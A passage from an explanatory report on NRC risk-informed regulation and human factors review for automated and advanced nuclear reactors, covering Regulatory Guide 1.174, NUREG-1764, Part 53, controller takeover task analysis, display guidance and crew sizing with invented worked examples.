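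A designer can make false starts rarer by requiring two sensors to agree before the system acts, but then a single failed sensor can prevent a necessary start. The crew also needs a way to stop a false start without blocking a necessary one.

### When an increase in risk is small enough

Owners of American reactors often need the NRC's approval for changes that affect a plant's licensing basis, the set of commitments and analyses on which its licence rests. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how an owner can use a PRA to support such a request. It has five principles:

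- The change complies with current regulations, unless the owner has asked for an exemption.
- The change is consistent with defence in depth.
- Sufficient safety margins remain.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The owner monitors the effects of the change.

Only the principle on increased risk has numerical guidelines. They cover core damage frequency and large early release frequency, both per reactor year. Large early release frequency is how often an accident would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could get to safety.

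| Region | Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without requiring the plant's total risk |
| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it if the totals are below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ respectively |
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Would not normally consider it |

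Even in Region III, the NRC expects an owner to look for ways to reduce risk if the total appears to be considerably higher than 10⁻⁴ for core damage or 10⁻⁵ for large early releases. The agency deliberately blurred the boundaries in its diagrams because a PRA is too approximate to settle a borderline case.

Automating the backup pump lowers the core damage frequency, so it meets the guideline for that measure, but the other principles still apply. As part of defence in depth, the owner has to consider errors by operators, maintenance workers and other staff. The NRC wants to know whether the change creates new human actions that are important to a layer of defence but can't be shown to be highly reliable, or makes existing errors much more likely, for example by increasing mental demands. A sensor that can defeat both the automation and its human backup is a weakness by this standard, even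 though the total risk has fallen.

It would be more troubling if the owner later removed the automation and relied on the crew again. The core damage frequency would rise by 8.9 × 10⁻⁷, a Region III increase that the NRC calls very small, but the plant would again depend on an action with a risk achievement worth of 10.9. The size of the increase also depends on how reliable the analyst assumes the crew to be. If h were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the increase would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, in Region II.

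The NRC therefore expects owners to test whether reasonable alternative assumptions would change the outcome. It distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a model, such as h, from uncertainty about the model itself and about what the model leaves out. The agency says that experts disagree about how to model human performance, and that analysts can't yet explicitly assess the influence of a plant's organisation.

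### Screening changes to human actions

In 1997 the NRC warned owners about replacing automatic safety actions with manual ones. NUREG-1764, which the NRC revised in 2007, covers that kind of change and others. An operator may have a new action, new steps in an old one, or the same steps with less time to perform them, as can happen when an owner raises a reactor's power. Reviewers use four steps to decide how closely to examine the action:

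1. A PRA analyst places the whole modification, equipment and people together, in one of the three regions of Regulatory Guide 1.174. If it is in Region I, the NRC will probably reject it.
2. The analyst calculates Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth for each affected action. To allow for uncertainty about people, the analyst sets the action's failure probability to 1.
3. Reviewers adjust the result for matters that the PRA can't measure, such as how well the design supports the task.
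4. They combine these findings and assign the action to a level of review.

| Level of review | Risk of the action | What the NRC examines |
|---|---|---|
| I | High | Most of the activities in NUREG-0711 |
| II | Medium | Analysis, interface, procedures, training and verification of the action, in less depth |
| III | Low | Usually only whether the risk really is low |

The second step is necessary because equipment improvements can hide the risk of a human action. If an owner installs a more reliable valve and also gives the crew a risky new task, the total risk may not change. The NRC gives a second reason: an owner might replace automation of proven reliability with a person whom the analyst only presumes to be reliable, as in the reverse change at the invented reactor.

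The NRC generally doesn't want actions in the highest risk region, but existing plants have some. One is the switchover of emergency cooling in pressurized water reactors, when the supply tank runs low and the pumps must start drawing water that has collected in the containment building.

Crews also take over automated tasks while the automation is under repair. For these temporary changes, analysts multiply the increase in core damage frequency by its duration. The boundaries between the regions are then 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. An increase of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year would be in Region I if it were permanent, but over two weeks it comes to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is in Region III. The NRC acknowledges that a strict reading of this method could permit large increases in risk for short periods.

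Park and colleagues (2025) report that some critics consider NUREG-1764 too conservative. When the NRC piloted a faster review process for changes with very low risk, NUREG-1764 gave far more cautious results than the other assessments. Some of this caution is inevitable if reviewers assume that the operator always fails. It may be acceptable in a tool used only to decide how carefully to review an action, although a longer review could discourage an owner from making a worthwhile upgrade.

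The other, more serious criticism is that reviewers may miss critical actions that have low importance values, such as recalibrating a sensor or returning a valve to its normal position after a test. In the invented example, an analyst could easily treat the sensor's failure probability of 0.001 as a property of the equipment and so leave the technician's work off the list of important human actions.

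Neither document has a 2026 revision. The NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, updated in February 2026, still lists Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.174 as the latest. The NRC's web page *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions (NUREG-1764)*, updated in August, has nothing newer than Revision 1.

However, the rules around them are changing. According to the Federal Register (2026), the NRC endorsed a new way for owners to evaluate changes to plants whose licensing basis comes largely from a PRA. In July it proposed a revision of its licensing rules that would, among other changes, widen the use of risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements. The agency's chairman expects the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC has also reissued its guide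 to judging whether a PRA is good enough for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, with minimal changes and for trial use.

### From the control room to the maintenance workshop

New reactor designs take the shift in the invented example much further. *Effects of an Advanced Reactor's Design, Use of Automation, and Mission* (Joe and Oxstrand, 2014) draws on published documents for PRISM, a small sodium-cooled reactor from GE Hitachi, to compare its operators' work with that at a pressurized water reactor. In several important accidents, PRISM's operators would not have to shut down the reactor, remove heat from the core or cool the containment building. They would still monitor the safety systems and start recovery work, and they would have new duties, such as watching for reactions between sodium and air or water and checking that the isolation valves had closed. PRISM was only a conceptual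 design, so the comparison is based on its designers' intentions rather than on observations of crews.

In the Swedish report, Blackett and colleagues apply a standard division of human errors into three types to small modular reactors. Type A errors happen before an accident and stay hidden, as when a technician leaves a valve closed after a test. Type B errors cause the accident, and Type C errors happen while the crew is responding to it. HRA has concentrated on Type C. They argue that if automation and passive features handle the response, fewer Type C errors are possible, but a Type A error can disable the systems on which the plant now relies. The crew may also have less opportunity to notice and correct it.

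Designers' statements can obscure the human actions on which safety depends. NuScale says its reactor needs no operator action for 72 hours after any accident the design must withstand, and GE Hitachi makes a similar statement about its BWRX-300. Blackett and colleagues take these statements to mean that the PRA credits no human actions in that period, not that people will have nothing to do. Operators would probably still check that the automatic systems had started, keep cooling pools full and step in if something failed. Because the PRA doesn't credit this work, the people who design displays and procedures may overlook it.

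One expert whom Blackett and colleagues interviewed pointed out that operators may want to help even when the design requires nothing of them, especially if they could avoid triggering an expensive passive system that works only once. An unnecessary intervention could interfere with a system that would otherwise have kept the core safe, and it would not appear on a list of actions the crew is supposed to perform.

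Blackett and colleagues had limited evidence, which came from open literature and interviews with experts. They counted only two commercial small modular reactors in operation, one in China and one in Russia. They found very little about field and maintenance work, partly because applicants often don't have to describe it to the regulator. The shift towards maintenance errors is therefore a prediction, though a well-reasoned one. According to SSM's *Safety at nuclear power plants*, a list of the regulator's publications, the project's second report has since appeared and classifies operators' tasks at small reactors cooled by ordinary water.

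Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have responded by widening the definition of an important human action. In their slides *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, Mortenson and Kovesdi count any action that directly affects the performance of something credited in the plant's safety, design or risk analyses. That includes maintaining the automation, and would include calibrating the invented sensor. They reject the idea that more automation does away with important human actions. The NRC likewise expects some important actions at new reactors to take place outside a control room, and it uses them in setting the scope of its human factors reviews.

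Mortenson and Kovesdi admit that, in some ways, anything can now be an important human action. A list drawn up on that basis would be too long to help designers set priorities. The British regulator, ONR, found a similar problem when it assessed the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor. The company had placed an extremely high number of operator actions in the top safety class and planned to revise its approach. A broad definition is sensible for collecting candidates, but designers still need the importance measures, or something like them, to rank them.

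Some new designs make that ranking harder. Mortenson and Kovesdi note that a developer may not use core damage frequency or may have no PRA. The same two formulas work with other measures of harm, such as the frequency of a given radiation dose, but only if the developer has a model that connects human actions to that harm.

### How much the thin data matter

The main objection to these calculations is that nobody has good data on human error in highly automated control rooms. Analysts developed most HRA methods for analogue plants, and Blackett and colleagues found that most of the models used to calculate probabilities lack data on complex interactions with automation. Park and colleagues add that existing error rates may not apply to new reactors, which may also need different performance shaping factors. ONR found that the HRA for the Rolls-Royce reactor relied on simple, deliberately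 pessimistic values. The regulator accepted this at an early stage of the design but wanted significant further work.

Simulator trials can't fill the gap quickly. To be 95% confident that a crew fails less than once in 100 attempts, an analyst would need about 300 successes in a row. *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* (Radziszewski and Sakurahara, 2026) proposes Bayesian inference, in which analysts start with a provisional estimate and revise it as evidence arrives. In an invented example, an analyst starts with a failure probability of 0.1 and gives it the weight of ten trials with one failure. The estimate would fall to about 0.03 after 20 successful trials and to 0.01 after 90. Running 90 trials is more practical than running 300, but the reduction comes from the analyst's initial judgement, which may be wrong.

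The objection is weaker when the purpose is to rank actions than when it is to obtain a precise probability, because an analyst can set a doubtful probability to 1 and recalculate the risk. In the automated version of the invented reactor, a crew that never managed to start the pump would raise the core damage frequency by only about 1%, so the owner would not need to know whether the crew fails once in ten attempts or once in three.

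But that reassurance depends on the other numbers. If the automation also failed ten times as often as its designers expected, and the crew never started the pump, the contribution would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, slightly worse than the original manual design. Analysts should therefore vary the uncertain numbers together as well as one at a time. Blackett and colleagues suggest that inherently safe designs could offset some of the uncertainty, because fewer accidents would depend on the crew, but they still call for a thorough analysis of what people do.

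Setting a probability to 1 does not help with an action that is missing from the model. Maintenance actions are the most likely to be missing, because there is so little information about maintenance. For example, if one technician uses a faulty instrument to calibrate the same sensor on six identical reactor modules, all six sensors will be wrong in the same way. An analyst who models each module separately would treat the six errors as unrelated and greatly underestimate the chance that they occur together.

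## Matching the depth of human factors review to risk

A plant's list of important human actions also influences how much human factors work its designers do. An applicant with many such actions has to show that people can perform them reliably, while one with few may propose a much smaller programme. The NRC uses this approach in 10 CFR Part 53, its 2026 licensing rule for new reactors, and in a procedure its staff use to write a separate review plan for each application.

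### What Part 53 requires

The NRC published its proposal for Part 53 in October 2024 and received 152 submissions, in which it counted 915 separate comments (NRC, 2026). The final rule took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The rule is optional, so a developer can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52.

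Section 53.730 contains the human factors requirements for anyone seeking an operating licence, or a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The text is in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. Four requirements bear directly on automation:

- **State-of-the-art human factors engineering.** The design must reflect it wherever people will perform safety or emergency functions, or keep the equipment for those functions available.
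- **A concept of operations.** This describes the plant's goals, the roles of people and automation, staffing and training, and how the plant will manage normal operation, emergencies, maintenance and testing.
- **A functional requirements analysis and function allocation.** The applicant shows how the plant satisfies each safety function, and assigns the functions to human action, automation, active or passive safety features, or inherent characteristics.
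- **A staffing plan.** The applicant explains who will run and support the plant, and the NRC approves the plan along with the licence.

After Three Mile Island, the rules required state-of-the-art human factors in control rooms. The wider Part 53 requirement would also cover the workshop where a technician calibrates the sensor that starts a backup pump, because the pump is unavailable if the calibration is wrong. The allocation requirement resembles what Dickerson and colleagues proposed, since the same allocation would have to include natural circulation, the crew and the control system.

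Some of Part 53's interface requirements come directly from the Three Mile Island accident. Operators must have a direct indication of whether a relief valve is open or closed, which the indicator light at the plant did not give them. Part 53 also keeps the safety parameter display and the bypass indication that HFES lists among the reforms after the accident.

### Plants that need their operators and plants that don't

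Part 53 divides plants into two classes. At a self-reliant-mitigation facility, the plant can bring an accident under control without human action. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria for the first class, in substance:

1. The plant meets the NRC's safety performance criteria without credit for human action in mitigating an event.
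2. The risk analysis shows that the plant also meets the criteria for each analysed event without such action.
3. The function allocation shows that no safety function relies on a credited human action.
4. The plant responds to events using only features that credible human errors can't disable and that don't credibly need manual operation when equipment fails.
5. The safety analyses identify no important human action that the plant needs for adequate defence in depth.

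The fourth criterion is especially hard to meet with automation. The invented reactor whose backup pump starts automatically would probably be interaction-dependent, because the crew has to start the pump if the automation fails. Even if the designers removed that need, a technician could disable the automation by miscalibrating its sensor. For the reactor to qualify, they would have to cool the core through an inherent characteristic or engineer protection against the technician's error.

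The plant's class determines who may operate it. Under eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, individually licensed operators and senior operators run interaction-dependent plants, while "generally licensed reactor operators", who have separate training and examination rules, run self-reliant ones. An applicant for an interaction-dependent plant must support its proposed crew with human factors analyses. An applicant for a self-reliant plant might have none to submit, in which case the NRC may limit its staffing review to checking that the plant meets the five criteria and that the operators can reliably perform their remaining duties.

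The operators monitor the reactor continuously, comply with the plant's technical limits, oversee maintenance, declare emergencies and notify the NRC. In an emergency, they may also have to authorise a departure from the licence conditions. Operators in both classes must be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they are working. An applicant needs an exemption to run a plant without licensed operators of either class.

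Two plants whose operators do similar work can fall into different classes. In load following, for example, a plant automatically changes its output in response to an outside signal, such as one from the grid. Part 53 requires a protection system, a control system or an operator to be able to refuse an unsafe demand immediately. The NRC treats an operator's refusal as preventing an event, not as defence in depth. A plant can therefore rely on an operator to refuse unsafe demands and still be self-reliant, but it would be interaction-dependent if the applicant also relied on that operator for defence in depth.

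Morrow and Hughes Green advise developers to define the concept of operations early, because the choice of class is key to the scope and depth of the human factors work. This is sensible, but developers then have to choose a class while many details of the automation are still uncertain.

### Five steps to a review plan

For large reactors, NRC reviewers follow the agency's standard guides, and applicants either conform to them or justify an alternative. In *Development of HFE Review Guidance for Advanced Reactors*, O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2021) examined eight small designs that used four reactor technologies and found that the existing guides only partly addressed the human factors questions these designs raised. They proposed a process in which reviewers instead use the guides as reference material and can leave out whatever doesn't apply.

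The NRC's March 2026 guidance, DRO-ISG-2023-03, turns this into five steps. Reviewers start gathering information in pre-application discussions. They draft the plan while deciding whether the application is complete enough to review.

| Step | Input | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Concept of operations, safety analyses, important human actions, human factors work done or planned | What about this plant matters to human performance? | A catalogue of characteristics, with sources and gaps |
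| Targeting | The catalogue | Which aspects of the design and operation may need review? | Candidate targets, with a reason for each |
| Screening | The targets and the applicant's human factors activities | Which activities matter most to each target? | A list of activities to review, with documents and dates |
| Grading | The targets, the activities and any standards the applicant used | What standard should each one meet? | Selected standards and guides |
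| Assembling the plan | The results of the first four steps | Is this enough to judge safety and compliance? | An approved plan with methods, staff and a schedule |

The NRC illustrates screening and grading with a computer-based procedure system that can carry out a sequence of steps automatically. Suppose an applicant's system isolates a damaged steam generator by closing six valves after the operator approves the whole sequence. The reviewer would first record what the system does, which documents describe it, which important human actions it supports, and what analyses and tests the applicant has planned. The reviewer would also record if the test schedule is missing, because the NRC needs to know when it can observe the tests.

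#### Choosing the targets

The reviewer selects targets by their risk importance, safety significance and uncertainty. Risk importance comes from quantitative or qualitative risk analysis. Safety significance also covers matters that a risk model may represent poorly, such as defence in depth. Uncertainty arises when a feature is new, when there is little operating experience with it or when it isn't yet designed in detail. An aspect of the design always becomes a target if the applicant wants an exemption from a rule for it.

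The procedure system could meet all three criteria. The crew uses it for an action that safety depends on, it could weaken the crew's role as a check on the automation, and automated sequences may be new to the plant's designers. The NRC also gives reviewers a list of 37 characteristics to consider, including hydrogen production, remote operation and the absence of a traditional control room. Reviewers don't have to target every characteristic on the list, and they can choose others.

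#### Choosing the activities

For each target, the reviewer selects the human factors activities that matter most. Every review plan for an operating or combined licence under Part 53 should address three activities, unless the underlying requirements don't apply:

- functional requirements analysis and function allocation
- the staffing plan
- the identification of important human actions, including a check of the methods behind any finding that there are none

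Elsewhere in the guidance, the NRC tells reviewers to include the human factors work behind the applicant's operating experience and procedure programmes, because Part 53 also requires those programmes. In practice, the minimum is therefore somewhat more than three.

Beyond this minimum, reviewers look for complementary activities, such as function allocation and task analysis. They also balance early analysis with late testing so they can check whether the finished screens reflect the analysis.

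To decide whether an activity can be left out of the review, the reviewer asks what can go wrong if it is skipped, how likely that is and what the consequences would be. These are the three questions that define risk. The NRC applies them to function allocation for the procedure system.

*What can go wrong?* NRC staff could miss a mistake in how the applicant defined the plant's functions or divided them between people and automation. For example, the applicant may have given the operator responsibility for stopping a wrong isolation, although the system closes all six valves too quickly for anyone to intervene.

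*How likely is it?* That depends on how likely the applicant is to have made a serious mistake and how likely the NRC's review is to find it. The reviewer considers the novelty of the design, the complexity of the analysis, the applicant's expertise, and the expertise and time available at the NRC. Later tests might also reveal the mistake. The NRC expects a largely qualitative judgement, but a simple formula shows how the factors combine:

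added chance that a mistake reaches the plant = *a* × *r* × (1 − *t*)

Here *a* is the chance of a serious mistake, *r* is the chance that the review would find it, and *t* is the chance that later testing would find it if the review didn't. With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, skipping the review raises the chance that a mistake reaches the plant by 2 percentage points. If *a* is 0.4 because the design is more novel, and *t* is 0.3 because the tests include few automation failure scenarios, the increase is 14 percentage points. The case for skipping an early review therefore depends heavily on the quality of the later tests.

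*What are the consequences?* The NRC would have less information to support its safety finding, and a poor allocation could cause more operating problems at the plant. In the example, the crew could lose cooling from an intact generator while the damaged one continued to leak.

Function allocation is an odd example, because it is one of the three activities that every plan should address. For an operating licence, the three questions can't normally justify leaving it out. They are more useful for deciding whether reviewers need to examine the allocation for this system, or how much time to spend on it.

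#### Choosing the standards and assembling the plan

In the grading step, the reviewer chooses the criteria for judging each target. For the design of the procedure system, the NRC suggests IEEE 1786, a 2022 guide from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, because it covers aspects of procedure automation that the 2020 edition of NUREG-0700 did not. Morrow and Hughes Green report that a newer edition of NUREG-0700 is out, so the reviewer would need to repeat the comparison. The reviewer could still use NUREG-0711 for the applicant's operating experience review and validation tests.

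When reviewers use a standard from outside the NRC, they check whether it has a traceable technical basis, whether independent experts have reviewed it, and whether its criteria just describe one vendor's product. They also consider whether its assumptions suit the plant. A guide written for a control room with several operators may not suit a plant where one person monitors the reactor from a small panel.

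There is still no established method for choosing a combination of automation features, so the NRC advises reviewers to consider other evidence, such as operating experience and performance-based tests, when they judge function allocation.

The reviewer then chooses between two ways of sampling the applicant's work. One is to examine different activities for different targets, for example the task analysis for the procedure system, the interface design for the alarms and the crew tests for remote operation. The other is to follow each target through every activity, from the first analysis to the finished plant. For the procedure system, this would show whether a concern about approving six valve movements at once influenced the screens, the training and the test scenarios.

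The first approach covers more of the plant, but it relies on the applicant having worked to a consistent standard. The second is better at finding places where one team failed to pass a problem on to the next. Reviewers can combine them by following a few targets all the way through and sampling the rest.

With either approach, the reviewer selects at least one target in every location where people support safety or emergency functions. The plan should include all important human actions, unless they overlap enough for a sample to represent the rest. It also states which documents NRC staff will read, which tests they will watch and when. Managers approve the plan and any later substantive change.

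### When an applicant finds no important human actions

Some developers of small reactors aim for designs with no important human actions. A finding that a design has none can reduce both the applicant's human factors programme and the NRC's review, so if the finding is wrong, a hazard could receive very little scrutiny from either.

The NRC therefore requires a justification. The applicant should either show that it looked for important actions through a comprehensive and detailed analysis, or explain why such an analysis isn't warranted. Reviewers check both the deterministic and the probabilistic analyses. They look in particular for human actions that provide defence in depth, back up the automatic start of a safety system or bring the reactor to a safe shutdown.

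An analysis can miss these actions in several ways. Part 53 lets applicants use other systematic methods instead of a PRA or alongside one. One such method, integrated safety analysis, comes from other nuclear facilities. Analysts using it may record that a pump failed when in fact nobody started it. They also treat human actions in isolation, so they can miss that one misunderstanding could cause several errors. Without a task analysis, there may be no record of who aligns the valves or notices that the automation has failed.

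In passive systems, small pressure differences drive natural circulation, so a modest loss of heat transfer can disrupt the flow. Operators can't test these systems in the usual way because there is no pump to start, and opening the valves doesn't recreate the heat of an accident. Inspections and valve position checks may therefore matter more than at an older plant.

The NRC has 12 guidelines for judging how an applicant identified its important actions. For an empty list, these lead to questions such as:

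- Did the team understand how people operate and maintain the plant?
- Is the model detailed enough to represent human actions at all?
- Did the analysts look at testing, calibration, inspection and maintenance?
- Did they look for human errors that could cause an accident, as well as those made while responding to one?
- Did they account for uncertainty and have someone check their work?

At the hypothetical reactor, the applicant would identify the technician's calibration of the sensor when answering the third question. The applicant would then have to add that action to the list or show that the design protects against the calibration error.

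The last of the 12 guidelines calls for a peer review or self-assessment, but Part 53 doesn't require a peer review of the risk analysis. Within the NRC, a risk analyst normally judges whether the applicant has found the right actions, and the human factors reviewer uses the resulting list to set the scope of the review. The NRC tells them to consult each other. This matters most when the list is empty, because the human factors reviewer may know about work that the risk model doesn't represent.

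### Changes to existing plants

The NRC designed the five steps mainly for new reactors. When the owner of an existing plant changes what operators do, NRC reviewers can use NUREG-1764 to decide how closely to examine the new actions. The owner has to decide much earlier how much human factors work to do.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which conducts research for electricity companies, has a risk-informed Human Factors Analysis Methodology in which the amount of analysis depends on the risk of the change. If an owner replaces a paper recorder with a screen showing the same value, a check that operators can find and read the value may be enough. A feedwater system that takes over control from the crew would justify a new function allocation, a task analysis and simulator trials. Work on this scale is much easier to fit into a project before the owner has chosen a control system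 than after the supplier has configured it.

Using the EPRI methodology doesn't by itself gain an owner the NRC's acceptance. In its 2026 guidance, the NRC lists nine other EPRI documents that reviewers of new reactors may find useful, on subjects such as alarms and control room modernisation, but not this one. The agency says that the list isn't an endorsement and doesn't rule out the use of other documents.

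The rules for existing plants may move closer to those for new ones, since one aim of the NRC's proposed revision of Parts 50 and 52 is to bring these older rules into line with Part 53. Power Magazine links the proposal to a May 2025 executive order requiring a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations.

### The uncertainty in early risk estimates

The argument for scaling is strongest when two plants differ greatly. At a large reactor, the crew may have to diagnose a tube rupture and isolate a steam generator within a limited time. A very small reactor may need only someone to monitor it and a shutdown button. If reviewers put the same effort into both control rooms, they would probably do more than necessary on the second and might neglect the remote connection or the maintenance it depends on. Morrow and Hughes Green also expect a graded review to make licensing more predictable,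 though they stress that developers still need to apply human factors engineering throughout the design.

The main objection is that reviewers set the scope when they know least about the plant. At the invented reactor, the crew's backup start of the pump hardly affects the risk if the automation fails only once in 1,000 demands. If the automation actually failed once in ten demands, a crew that never started the pump would nearly double the risk. An action that looked unimportant during the application could then deserve careful design and testing.

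The NRC acknowledges that new features and unfinished designs can make the analyses behind the selection less complete and less accurate, so it treats uncertainty as a reason to examine a feature more closely. This works well when reviewers can see the uncertainty, such as when nobody has operated a particular kind of automation before, but less well when analysts have overlooked an action, because that action won't be in the catalogue to be flagged as uncertain.

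Other parts of the process offer some protection. Reviewers sample every location where people support safety, so they may find an action that is missing from the risk model. They also update the characterisation as new material arrives. But they work to a licensing schedule, and any substantial change to the plan needs management approval. A problem that emerges during the final crew tests may therefore be hard to accommodate, even though the process allows for it.

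A full review under NUREG-0711 also relies on risk estimates, which the applicant uses to identify important human actions. However, it includes other activities, such as task analysis and testing, that give reviewers more chances to notice an omission. Scaling deliberately removes some of those chances. The reduction in work is reasonable if the remaining checks are good, but the process then depends much more on individual reviewers' judgement. Two competent reviewers could choose different targets for the same plant, and Part 53 is too new for anyone to know how much such differences matter in practice.

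The check on important human actions is therefore a poor place to save effort. If reviewers accept an incomplete list of these actions, they may choose the wrong targets throughout the review, which could do more harm than missing a fault in one alarm display because they spent too little time on it.

### Part 57

The NRC is also developing 10 CFR Part 57 for microreactors and other designs whose accidents would have low consequences. On 1 May, it published a proposed rule for licensing large numbers of microreactors and reactors with comparable risks (Federal Register, 2026), having considered amending Part 50 or Part 52 instead. In July, Morrow and Hughes Green described Part 57 as still under development.

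Until Part 57 is final, a microreactor developer can apply under Part 53, and NRC staff can use the five steps to plan the human factors review. An early mistake in that review would be more serious if many identical reactors were licensed. If the analysts overlooked a calibration error that could disable the automation, every reactor built to the design would have the same weakness.

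## Tasks, displays and crew size after automation

Once designers know which functions stay with people, they must make sure a crew can do the work with the displays, time and staffing it will have. They start with task analysis, which Morrow and Hughes Green describe as identifying what operators must perceive, decide and do. In a highly automated plant, taking over from a failed controller needs this analysis more than most tasks, because operators do it rarely and get little warning.

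### Taking over from a failed controller

In an invented example, a controller holds the water level in a steam generator at 50% of the instrument's range by adjusting a feedwater valve. The controller fails and partly closes the valve, so the level falls by 5 percentage points a minute. An alarm sounds at 35%, and at 20% the protection system trips the reactor.

| Part of the task | What happens | Seconds |
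|---|---|---|
| Cue | The operator notices the alarm | 20 |
| Information | The operator compares the water level, feedwater flow, steam flow and valve position | 50 |
| Decision | The operator concludes that the controller has failed, and that the pump and valve still work | 40 |
| Action | The operator switches to manual and opens the valve | 20 |
| Plant response | The level stops falling | 40 |

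The task takes 170 seconds. The alarm comes (35 − 20) / 5 = 3 minutes, or 180 seconds, before the trip. This leaves the crew a margin of only 10 seconds, which one phone call would use up.

The designers could add people, automate the takeover or give the operator an earlier cue. If an alarm sounded as soon as the level was 3 points below its target, the crew would have (47 − 20) / 5 = 5.4 minutes, or 324 seconds, and the margin would grow to 154 seconds. But this alarm would also sound for harmless fluctuations, and operators might learn to ignore it.

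The times are estimates, so analysts should vary them. If the decision took two minutes instead of 40 seconds, the whole task would take 250 seconds, and the crew would have enough time with the earlier alarm but not with the later one. Missing the deadline here would lead only to an unplanned shutdown, because the protection system acts without the crew. For an important human action, designers would want a larger margin and times measured in a simulator.

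They also have to repeat the analysis for each way the controller can fail. Suppose its level sensor sticks at 50%. The controller then won't correct a falling level, and an alarm connected to the same sensor stays silent. The operator's only cue might be that less water is entering the generator than is leaving as steam. The crew has to take the same action as before, but it needs a second sensor, or an alarm that compares the two flows, to know that it should act.

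### What the displays have to show

Gathering information and making the decision take 90 of the operator's 130 seconds, so a better display could save the most time there. The table matches five things the operator needs to know with guidance in the 2020 edition of the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700).

| What the operator needs to know | For the level controller | Relevant guidance |
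|---|---|---|
| What it is doing | Target and actual level, commanded and actual valve position | Show the automation's goals and progress, together with the equipment it controls |
| Why | Which sensors it is using, and whether they agree | Show its inputs, their quality and its method, and let operators ask for the basis of its actions |
| What it will do next | The trend in the level, and a notice before it changes mode | Show progress towards the goal, the points at which the mode changes and the conditions for stopping |
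| Its limits | The range of reactor power for which engineers designed it | Show how reliable it is in the current situation |
| How to take control | A manual control on the same screen as the level | Let operators redirect it, stop it and take over |

The last guideline has an exception for automation that is mandatory or does something people can't, such as tripping the reactor. For those functions, the operator mainly acts as a backup.

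To show how reliable the automation is, the NRC suggests a colour code. Green means that conditions match those for which engineers designed the automation, yellow means that they have begun to differ, and red means that operators can't rely on it. The code would help if the plant moved outside the controller's normal power range, but not with the stuck sensor, because the system would detect no change and stay green.

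Some guidelines for on-screen controls also matter during a takeover. Operators should not be able to activate a control on a touchscreen that has gone blank. Software should correct typing mistakes only in tasks such as finding a display, never in commands to the plant. An input device that controls several parameters should start from the current value of the one the operator selects. Similarly, the feedwater valve should stay at its current position when the operator switches it to manual, because a jump to a default position would create a second disturbance for the operator to deal with.

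These criteria are not legal requirements, and a reviewer can accept a design that departs from one. Nearly all the guidelines on automation displays come from a single 2015 technical report. In the experiments with licensed crews, only displays of simple automatic devices showed a benefit, so the evidence for the guidance is stronger for a level controller than for a system that plans ahead.

In the current edition of *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) made minor updates to the sections on information displays, user interaction, large panels, on-screen controls and communication. They edited the whole document for readability but don't list the automation section among those updated, so the substance of the 2020 guidelines on automation should still apply.

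The main addition is Section 15, on how displays, alarms, controls and procedures work together. It covers monitoring, planning and carrying out a response, and teamwork, and it collects the guidance on displays that a whole crew shares. Without this section, the alarm list, level trend, written procedure and manual control could each meet its own guidelines and still be on four different screens. If the designers put them on one screen, gathering the information might take 15 seconds instead of 50, and deciding might take 15 instead of 40. That would cut the operator's part of the takeover from 130 seconds to 70.

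### From task times to crew size

Suppose that one control room runs eight of these reactors, and a faulty software update disables all eight level controllers at once. Each takeover occupies an operator for 130 seconds. The level needs another 40 seconds to recover, but the operator can move on to the next reactor in the meantime. An operator who takes over *n* reactors in turn finishes in time if

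130*n* + 40 ≤ 324.

Each operator can therefore keep two reactors from tripping, so eight reactors need four operators. With the better screen, the condition is 70*n* + 40 ≤ 324, so each operator can handle four reactors and the crew falls to two. But if the owner adds a 30-second check to each takeover, each operator can again handle only two reactors and the crew returns to four.

Small changes in the estimates can double the calculated crew size, so this arithmetic is better for choosing which scenarios to test than for deciding how many people are needed. It also leaves out the work of directing the crew, talking to staff in the plant and notifying the authorities, and it doesn't account for people slowing down when several alarms compete for their attention. Average workload is an even worse guide to crew size, since these operators would have almost nothing to do on most days.

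The traditional rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets fixed crew numbers without such calculations. A site with a single operating reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators, who hold a higher licence and direct the others. The minimum is the same whether the screens allow a takeover in 70 seconds or 130. The rule's table covers at most two reactors per control room, and a separate clause requires a licensed operator at the controls for every reactor that contains fuel.

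Under Part 53, the applicant instead proposes a crew and justifies it. DRO-ISG-2023-02, the NRC's guidance for judging these plans, builds on NUREG-1791, which the agency wrote in 2005 for owners seeking exemptions from the fixed staffing numbers. An NRC safety evaluation that NuScale (2021) published with its own staffing plan describes the process. Reviewers ask whether the proposed crew would keep the public about as safe as compliance with the existing rules would. They examine the analysis behind the plan and tests in which crews try it out. Another NRC method helps them find the conditions that would produce the heaviest workload so that the tests include them.

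A justified staffing plan can fit the plant much better than a fixed number of operators, but it depends on the quality of the scenarios used to test it. If the applicant for the eight-reactor plant tested only single controller failures, two operators would seem to be more than enough, even with the old screens.

### NuScale's crew of six, then three

NuScale designed a plant in which one control room runs up to 12 small reactors, or modules. Under the clause on fuelled reactors, the plant would have needed as many as 12 licensed operators at the controls. In September 2015, the company proposed six for the whole plant, three of them senior operators.

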